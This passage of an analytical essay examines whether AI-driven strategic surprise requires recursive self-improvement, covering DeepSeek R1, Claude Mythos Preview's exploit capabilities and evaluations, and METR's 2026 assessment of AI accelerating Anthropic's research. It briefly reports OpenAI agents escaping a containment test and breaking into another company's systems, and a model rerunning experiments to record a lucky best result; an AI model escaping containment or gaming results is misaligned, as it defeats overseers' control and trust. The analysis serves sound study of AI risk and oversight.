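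R1 also cast doubt on US chip export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Amodei disagreed, arguing that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals and that the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. The United States did not ban exports of the H800 until October 2023, so DeepSeek's H800s were probably legal when Nvidia shipped them. Either way, officials who had relied on the controls to keep Chinese models well behind now had to explain why one had come so close.

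R1 meets the requirement of a major response least well. A testing programme and a congressional report are small compared with the decision to pursue a hydrogen bomb, and a fall in share prices is not a government response. R1 surprised officials, but it was only a borderline strategic surprise, so one could reasonably reject it as a counterexample to the necessity claim.

### AI's part in making R1

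Models did help to produce R1. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add them intentionally. Critics have accused the company of deliberately training on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation. Amodei took no position on this.

Even if the accusation is true, distillation is not recursive self-improvement in the sense that matters here. It transfers an ability from a model that has it to one that lacks it, which helps a follower catch up. It doesn't improve the leading model or give the follower a way to make the next advance sooner.

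DeepSeek's use of its own models looks more like a loop. An R1-series model supplied reasoning examples for V3. V3 rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a readable style, graded answers and chose between pairs of replies to produce training data for R1. An older model wrote programs that generated tests for coding problems. But people designed each of these steps, and human annotators checked the rewritten examples. Guo and colleagues also credit the main ideas to individual researchers, such as Junxiao Song, who proposed the group comparison.

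The results do not look like those of a self-reinforcing process. After all the later stages, including training on hundreds of thousands of examples written by an intermediate version, R1 scored only 1.9 points higher on AIME than R1-Zero. It improved far more on tests of writing and following instructions, the skills those stages were meant to improve. People chose R1-Zero's training problems and wrote the scoring rule, and the model did not redesign the training method, though the paper describes the training as "self-evolution".

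DeepSeek's programmers may also have used AI assistants, as many programmers did by 2024. R1 would then be a product of AI-assisted research, but there is no sign that the assistance changed the pace of progress. If R1 counts as a strategic surprise, it is evidence against the general version of the necessity claim. It has little bearing on the builders' version. Guo and colleagues were struck when R1-Zero began to stop mid-solution, write "wait" and check its work, but they had succeeded in building what they set out to build, a model that reasoned better.

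## Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and withheld it from general release, largely because it was so good at breaking into software. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack, whereas DeepSeek had intended R1's main skill. Anthropic also measured whether its progress had sped up and investigated whether AI was the cause. This case bears more directly than any other on whether strategic surprise from AI requires recursive self-improvement.

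### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, and a model can be much better at one than the other. Defenders mostly want to find flaws to fix them, though a working exploit helps confirm that a flaw is real.

Mythos Preview's clearest gain was in producing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its own tests, compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. Given a set of known flaws in the Firefox web browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The browser's makers had already repaired the flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defences,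 so the result does not show that Mythos Preview could break into an up-to-date copy of Firefox. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, adds that nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, but that Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when the testers removed them.

Other tests used fully patched software. Mythos Preview took full control of ten targets across about a thousand open-source projects, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none. Carlini and colleagues also report thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The search that found it cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Human specialists checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with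 its severity rating in 89 percent of them. But more than 99 percent of the flaws had not yet been patched, so Anthropic could describe very few of them, and outsiders had to take much of this on trust.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an early outside check by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts.

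Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. This was a solid improvement, but an observer who counted only completed takeovers would have seen a new ability appear suddenly, as with the emergent abilities of earlier language models.

The simulated network was easier than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether well-defended systems were at risk. The model failed a second exercise, which simulated industrial equipment. In a later test, the version that Anthropic gave its partners completed that exercise in 3 of 10 attempts.

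### Project Glasswing and the response

Anthropic released the model to a limited group, which could use it only for security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

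The restricted release was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compared them to fuzzers, programs that hunt for flaws by feeding software random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now depend on them. Carlini and colleagues thought that attackers could still gain the advantage in the short term if AI companies released their models carelessly. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) named the model's skill with exploits as a primary reason for the restricted release.

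Software firms were soon fixing far more flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious flaws publicly disclosed by 21 notable organisations and found that the number was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of its usual break-in testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw.

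Governments were involved from the start, but their role is harder to measure. Anthropic said it was in ongoing discussions with American officials about the model's uses in attack and defence. In response to its own results, the British institute urged organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the arrangement with a broader scheme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models.

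### How far ahead of the trend it was

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several hacking tests, and no catastrophe followed its release. Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June and treated exploits and discovery separately.

For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Part of the disagreement came from confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 came close to an early version that some testers had used, but not to the stronger one that Anthropic released in April. Several older benchmarks had also become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

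The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Recorded flaws surged at the same time as spending on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them as widely. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented.

The best test of this came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one flaw of low severity and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl is only one program, and one of the most heavily checked in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Still, the result suggests that AI was already good at finding flaws and that the jump was in other abilities.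 Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's practical advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, both of which save human time.

The seven months matter because defenders work to deadlines. An organisation that expected to face this level of skill in November 2026 would have had seven months less to prepare than it thought.

### The test for acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to watching for when AI starts to speed up AI development. One of the two conditions that would meet the policy's threshold is that automating research speeds up progress dramatically, fitting roughly two years of progress into one. Mythos Preview was the first model for which the company used a capability index to track this.

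The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. It uses item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare people who have sat different exams. The method places model ability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50 percent on it. Because each score depends on both the model and the benchmark, the method can rate a model that has taken only some of the tests. Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

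It then plotted its best models against time and fitted two straight lines that met at a chosen earlier model, the breakpoint:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint ÷ points gained per year before it

A ratio of 1 would mean no acceleration. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after. With the break at Opus 4.6, the figures were 15.7 and 67.4.

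The range is wide because so few models fall after the breakpoint. Only about two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the highest ratio depends almost entirely on one new model and its date. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the ratio of 4.3 would have been closer to 2.9. The model's score was also uncertain, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure a model this good, and another reasonable choice of benchmarks could have changed the score. Anthropic checked whether every new model had looked like a break with the trend when it came out, and removed groups of benchmarks and models to see how much the result changed. It concluded that progress had sped up, but it could not determine by how much.

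The model's distance above the earlier trend line is a less volatile measure of the jump. Anthropic later put this distance at about 5.8 points, on a trend of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was therefore about five months ahead of trend in general ability, compared with Epoch AI's figure of seven months for exploits.

### Why Anthropic thought AI was not the cause

The slope ratio measures how much progress sped up and gives no reason for it. Anthropic offered four reasons for denying that AI had doubled the pace:

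1. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify. They traced these to human research, done without significant help from the AI models of the time.
2. The measure looks backward. Any AI help that went into Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own effect on later ones had yet to appear.
3. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four, compared with using no AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress.
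4. In the first weeks, staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. On inspection, each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind.

The interviews are the most important evidence because they concern what caused the jump, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic considers the details sensitive and did not publish them, though it gave more information to some external reviewers. Researchers may also forget or underrate how much a coding assistant contributed to an idea they regard as their own. Anthropic also had an interest in the answer, because a finding that AI had doubled the pace would have meant that the model crossed a threshold in Anthropic's own policy.

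The argument about timing concerns whether Mythos Preview itself was dangerous as an AI researcher, which is what Anthropic needed to know. A jump caused by earlier models would not have shown that. But if Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had sped up the work enough to cause the jump, the case would support the claim that surprise requires self-improvement, or at least leave it open.

The productivity argument depends on how much progress responds to researchers' output. Economists call this an elasticity. If the elasticity is *e*, then multiplying output by *m* multiplies progress by *m* to the power *e*. It is below 1 because researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas at scale, and AI help with their work does not give them more chips. Anthropic did not publish its estimate, but it thought that a doubling of progress would need an uplift roughly ten times larger than the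 one it observed. An uplift of about 40 that only doubles progress implies an elasticity of about 0.19:

| Elasticity | Effect on progress of a fourfold uplift | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 times | About 40 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |

At Anthropic's implied value, AI help speeds up progress by about 30 percent, which is far too little to explain even the lowest slope ratio, 1.86. At a value of 0.4, the speedup would nearly explain that ratio. Nobody outside the company can tell which value is right, and the fourfold figure is also uncertain because it comes from an informal poll that 130 staff chose to answer.

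Two other facts support Anthropic's conclusion. The fourfold uplift came from Mythos Preview, which was built with help from weaker models. The old trend also included whatever help earlier models had given, so only an increase in that help could have made the trend steeper. AI could explain the whole jump only if both the elasticity and the recent growth in AI's usefulness were well above Anthropic's estimates.

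The inflated early claims show how easily people overestimate AI's part in research. In some cases, staff credited the model with a discovery when it had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. But Anthropic checked only claims that the model had done something impressive, so it would have missed contributions that nobody thought to claim. It partly acknowledged this.

### How well the model could do research

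Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly because staff had used the model heavily and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

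The failures Anthropic published are fairly ordinary. When an employee asked the model to write a technical tutorial, it made four factual errors, and some remained after two requests to check the facts. In another task, to make some code run faster, it finished by running about 160 more experiments, many on identical code, trying to get a lucky measurement it could record as a new best.

An outside group gave Mythos Preview a harder research task based on unpublished work in machine learning. It rediscovered four of the five main insights, which might have taken an experienced engineer several days to a week. Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers considered the new model a significant step up, although they noted that the task was unusually easy to check and that the model was often overconfident. Opus 4.6's score is more relevant to the origins of the jump, because a model that found two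 of five insights on such an easily checked task could help human researchers but is unlikely to have led the work that produced its successor.

Mythos Preview passed Anthropic's thresholds for top human performance on all but one of the company's automated research tasks, so these tasks no longer gave evidence that the model fell short. Anthropic relied on its own judgement instead, and reported less confidence in its conclusion than for any earlier model.

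Two months later, Anthropic repeated the index test on a successor, Claude Mythos 5. If Mythos Preview had started a self-improvement loop, Mythos 5 should have risen further above the old trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model was about as far above the trend as Mythos Preview had been, which looks like a single upward shift followed by the former rate of progress. This is better evidence than the interviews, because compounding gains would be hard to miss on the index. But two months is a short time for a loop to affect the index, and AI could still have contributed to a single shift.

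AI contributed to Mythos Preview in a loose sense, since the training data included text that other models had generated. R1's developers had used models in the same way without starting a self-improvement loop. On the available evidence, Mythos Preview came from AI-assisted research, and human advances caused most or all of the jump.

### Whether the builders expected the skill

Carlini and colleagues describe the model's hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in programming, reasoning and the ability to work alone. They say the same improvements made it better at fixing software flaws. If they are right, the developer produced one of the model's most dangerous abilities unintentionally, through ordinary research.

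Another possible explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks. Hacking suits reinforcement learning, as mathematics does, because it is much easier to check whether an attack succeeded than to carry one out. There is plenty of open-source software to practise on, and Anthropic already had tools for training models to program, as well as hacking exercises from its safety tests. A large gain in one field is often a sign that a developer trained for it. On this view, hacking improved for the same reason competition mathematics did in 2025, and other companies could repeat the result within about a year with a smaller model.

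This explanation is plausible, but it isn't based on inside information, and it conflicts with a direct statement by people who knew what the training contained. Anthropic had reasons to prefer its own version, since few companies would want to announce that they had trained a model to attack computers. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can avoid training a model specifically on exploits while training it heavily on tasks like debugging, which use much the same skills.

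The size of the jump is a weak test of Anthropic's account. If Anthropic had trained directly for hacking, the model should be much further ahead of the trend in hacking than in general capability. It is an estimated seven months ahead in hacking and five in general capability, and Epoch AI's interval for the hacking estimate, 3 to 13 months, includes five. The two indexes use different benchmarks and trends, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no strong reason to reject Anthropic's account.

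Under both explanations, the model's abilities came from human researchers' work, so which one is correct matters little for the general version of the necessity claim. It does matter for the builders' version, because the model's success would hardly have surprised Anthropic if the company had trained it to attack software.

There is little evidence of what Anthropic expected beforehand. In March 2026 it wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues quote this to show how quickly the ability to exploit flaws emerged. But Anthropic was describing an existing model and made no prediction about the next one. Its staff had also had an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so the remark doesn't show what the company believed before it had the new model. Early signs during training had suggested that Mythos Preview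 would be very strong in general, and Anthropic reviewed the model's safety for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely.

The company's safety policy is better evidence. Anthropic adopted a new version in February that set out the dangers it planned for. Under this policy, it assessed Mythos Preview for risks from known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developers' intentions, and automated research. Two months after adopting the policy, it withheld its best model because of hacking, which was not among these risks. Anthropic stated that the policy had not required the decision. The omission doesn't show that the company expected hacking to be harmless, and it had been testing its models' hacking skills for some time. Even so, the episode suggests that it did not expect hacking to be the first skill to keep a model off the market.

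### Who had warned

Several people outside the AI companies had given warnings. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told American security officials in a RAND report, *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (Danzig, 2025), that they urgently needed to prepare, and he criticised the government for failing to do so.

He explained his reasoning in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, nine months before the announcement. He thought AI was already automating both the defence of software and attacks on it, and that whoever used this automation first would have a large but "perishable" advantage. A defender who repaired its systems early would be much safer, and an attacker who broke in early could plant tools in an opponent's systems and use them as a threat. Project Glasswing closely follows the defensive half of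 this argument, although it was organised by a company rather than the Defense Department.

Danzig also argued that the important changes would come before artificial general intelligence (AGI). He expected AI to be "spiky", with rapid progress in some skills and slow progress in others. He thought officials used the prospect of AGI as an excuse for doing little in the meantime, and compared them to officers in the 1990s who did not want to vaccinate troops against anthrax because they hoped for a vaccine against every biological weapon. A government that watched only for recursive self-improvement would make a similar mistake.

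The reasons he gave for the inaction resemble the institutional blind spots of 1973. He said the Defense Department was well aware of AI and needed to "get out of bed". In his view, few senior officials had real expertise, and the department was remote from the companies developing the technology. The Army, Navy and Air Force each argued for their own kind of warfare, and because cyber warfare had no separate service, it got too little weight in budgets and promotions. His interviewer, Teddy Collins, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, described another weakness. Officials told him they understood how important AI was, then predicted it might make some existing process 30 percent faster within 18 months.

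Others at RAND gave similar warnings. In March 2025 Mitre had urged the government to prepare plans for a technological surprise, although his example was China getting ahead. In November, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) advised policymakers to expect AI-enabled attacks and to decide in advance how they would respond. It described the timing and the exact abilities as unknown. The British institute had tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and had seen the models progress from struggling with beginners' exercises to completing some expert ones.

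So the direction of progress was known, but nobody seems to have forecast the date, or that the jump would be in exploits. These warnings were more like King Hussein's than Ashraf Marwan's last message, because they were correct about the danger but didn't say when it would come.

### How much of a strategic surprise it was

Mythos Preview led to a more substantial response than R1 did. Anthropic gave up immediate income from general sales of its best model, committed up to $100 million in free use, and persuaded competitors such as Google to join a common effort. Software companies changed their work for months. These actions meet the requirement for a documented response that costs money or holds back a product.

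The evidence that officials expected something different is weaker. No government seems to have published a plan that assumed AI would lack this skill in 2026. Danzig and Collins describe officials who expected modest changes, but that is testimony about a general attitude, given before the event. If a strategic surprise requires a government to have been demonstrably wrong, Mythos Preview is only a probable example. It qualifies more easily if the leaders of major AI and software companies also count as responsible decision makers, which is reasonable when they control both the dangerous technology and the systems at risk.

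The surprise in April was about what a model could do when someone directed it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and that surprise was about how AI systems behave.

Mythos Preview left rivals and defenders time to respond. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of the trend in exploits and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, so a competitor improving from GPT-5.5's level at the usual rate would need around four months to catch up. Anthropic gives software makers 90 days to repair a flaw it reports, plus up to 45 more, before it publishes the details, for a total of up to about four and a half months. On these rough figures, the head start was about as long as defenders needed for the flaws Anthropic had already reported, which left no extra time for those it was still checking.

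## How far AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it attributed its faster progress to human research. Seven months later, after studying the company's internal records, outside evaluators concluded that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. This is not yet recursive self-improvement, which would also require the gains to compound. Whether they do depends on how quickly good ideas run out and how long each round of improvement takes.

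### Why the loop can speed up or fade

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, considered what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research and nobody added any chips. More efficient software lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers, who then look for further improvements. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The result depends on *r*, the number of times that software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles:

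software capability = constant × (total research effort so far) to the power *r*

If *r* is 2, software doubles whenever total effort grows by a factor of 1.41. Each doubling then takes 1.41 times as much new research as the one before, but there is twice as much AI labour to do it, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much new research, and twice the labour needs twice as long to do it. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. Starting from a doubling that takes 12 months:

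| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

If *r* is 0.5, the software improves by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls. If *r* is 2, each doubling is so much faster than the last that infinitely many would fit into 41 months.

This calculation assumes that research needs only labour and that twice the labour does twice the research, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson looked at two obstacles, the months it takes to train a new system from scratch and the cost of large experiments, and saw possible ways around both. They also judged from past research on algorithms that *r* could be above 1. But their loop starts only when AI can do all of the research. Until then, better software speeds up only the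 part that AI does.

### How long each round takes

When *r* is above 1, capability in a model of this kind approaches a vertical asymptote, a date by which it would pass every finite level. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds, because someone has to design, train and deploy an AI model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

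If every round takes six months, only 20 rounds fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so there is no asymptote. An asymptote requires the rounds to shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would do this, since they add up to two years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would not, because their sum grows without limit even though they also shrink towards zero. The size of the gains matters little, as long as they too add up without limit. Adding one point per round would produce an asymptote on the first schedule, but even multiplying ability a millionfold per round would not produce one on the second.

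Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades. As an invented example, suppose each round doubles a model's ability, the first round takes six months, and each later round is 10 percent shorter until rounds reach a minimum of two months. Growth is faster than exponential for about three and a half years, then settles at a doubling every two months, or 64-fold a year. Ord considers this kind of growth much more likely than growth that approaches a vertical asymptote.

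If AI made research a constant ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. People could therefore run short of time even if the curve of progress had no asymptote.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of its training and time with researchers who could explain the numbers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, although the companies it evaluates have given it free use of their models.

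Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The public part of their evidence comes from the capability index Anthropic had used to test Mythos Preview for acceleration. Brinsa reports that scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress for a while before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

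Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

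The index result for Claude Mythos 5 in June had suggested a one-time jump, but data on unreleased models made a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a one-time jump was a fair reading of the public models, but that nobody can maintain that reading once the internal models are included.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose that the redactions affected its conclusions, but readers still have to take much of its judgement on trust. The removed evidence might not be conclusive anyway, since METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations.

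### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

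Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR's figure gives AI credit for extra chips. Researchers who can try more ideas need more computing power to test them, so a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to give them more. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

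If labour and research computing both double, progress doubles. Doubling labour alone would have raised it by 46 percent, slightly less than half of that gain. By this reasoning, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration at Anthropic. This does not contradict what METR ruled out, because computing power for experiments is different from computing power for training the final model.

The 80 percent figure may well be too high, because AI-attributable acceleration excludes gains from more computing power. Under that definition, AI gets no credit for the extra chips, though one could argue that it should if the company would not have used them otherwise.

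Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts METR's estimate and works out how much faster researchers must have become. Overall progress comes from better software and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Because experiments need chips as well as labour, the labour required grows with roughly the square of that speedup, to four to nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

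In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which is similar to Cotra's estimate. The figure in the spring survey was a fourfold increase in output. The polls only weakly support Cotra's estimate, because staff voted with emoji in a chat channel and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Anthropic's calculation in April implied that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold uplift. On that basis, a twelvefold uplift makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

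An estimate based on the amount of code is more cautious. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher expressing a personal view in July, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were producing eight times as much code as in its early years. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, standard economic formulas imply that each was about 2.8 times as productive. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI tends to write longer code than people do and some of it is barely useful. For an uplift of 2.8, Greenblatt's formula implies that software research is almost 1.8 times as fast. Overall progress would speed up less, since part of it comes from the computing power used for training. But AI probably helps with more than coding, and Anthropic had better models by October.

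METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that avoids some of these problems. Researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that newer models help more on such a task. The pilot did not measure how much they help with deciding what to research, which is where many sceptics expect the bottleneck.

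METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. One reason for caution in Cotra's argument is that AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace, because the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate while ideas run out faster than before. If the models stopped getting better at research, progress would slow again.

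AI was probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic substantially by October 2026. It is less clear that the gains were compounding. A rate that doubled and then held steady would not be recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, and one year of data, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, cannot distinguish it from a rate that is still rising. METR's evidence mostly concerned AI helping people with research, although staff described early signs of AI working more independently in parts of model training.

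### What Anthropic reported during the year

Anthropic's public statements moved slowly towards METR's view over the year. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In its April document on Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of research.

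In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa describes a private version of the same risk report, in which the company's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible, but thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

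Mowshowitz reports estimates of at least 1.5 in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September, and about 1.7 in the one for a Claude Haiku model. Together with METR's 1.9, these figures could reflect an upward trend, but the uncertainty in each is larger than the differences between them, and METR had data on more models.

At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Days later it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not meet the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects strongly to this decision because METR had just estimated a speedup of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

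As Cotra explains it, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. Anthropic has some room to disagree with METR about the pace, since METR measured the speedup against March 2024 to October 2025, which included a slow stretch. But the threshold requires only that Anthropic expect that pace, and that AI be a plausible cause of it. A company that thinks it may meet the threshold imminently is close to expecting that pace already, so Mowshowitz's objection is reasonable.

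METR's assessment covered only Anthropic. OpenAI had reported gains in code and experiments in September but expected overall progress to lag behind them. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers together is the closest thing to a measurement of Anthropic's rivals, but it does not show how much AI contributed at any of them.

### Which surprises were still free of self-improvement

DeepSeek released R1 nine months before the acceleration that METR measured, and the large forecasting errors about mathematics in 2022 came even earlier, so METR's findings are no reason to reconsider either case.

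Mythos Preview is a less clear-cut case than it looked in April. Anthropic's staff had an early version on 24 February 2026, so much of the work on it was probably done in late 2025. Kwa reports that Anthropic's code output per person in the last quarter of that year was 2.5 times its earlier level. By the same formulas as before, this made each researcher about 1.6 times as productive and software research about 1.3 times as fast. Over the five months from October to February, that speedup gains about a month and a half. Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of the trend in general ability, so AI's help would explain less than a third of the jump. This rough calculation counts only AI's help with code. Still, it fits METR's view that other factors mattered a great deal in late 2025, and Mythos Preview remains mainly a product of human research.

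The mathematical results from the second half of 2026 leave open whether recursive self-improvement is necessary for strategic surprise. Internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, when AI was probably responsible for much of Anthropic's acceleration. Without AI's help, models of the same quality might have arrived some months later. Nobody outside OpenAI can make even this rough judgement about Astra. The question is also open for any other surprise that depends on how early a leading model arrived in late 2026.

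A surprise about an AI system's behaviour depends less on the pace of research. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to contain them and broke into another company's systems. Slower research might have delayed the agents, but it would not have made the environment more secure.

### What a loop would add

Faster progress gives outsiders less time to understand each change. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic. In that time the company, working at twice its old pace, made progress that would previously have taken about five months. If the pace doubled again, it would make about ten months' worth during an assessment of the same length. A government could hire more evaluators, but it could not easily speed up interviews, drafting and negotiation over redactions by the same factor.

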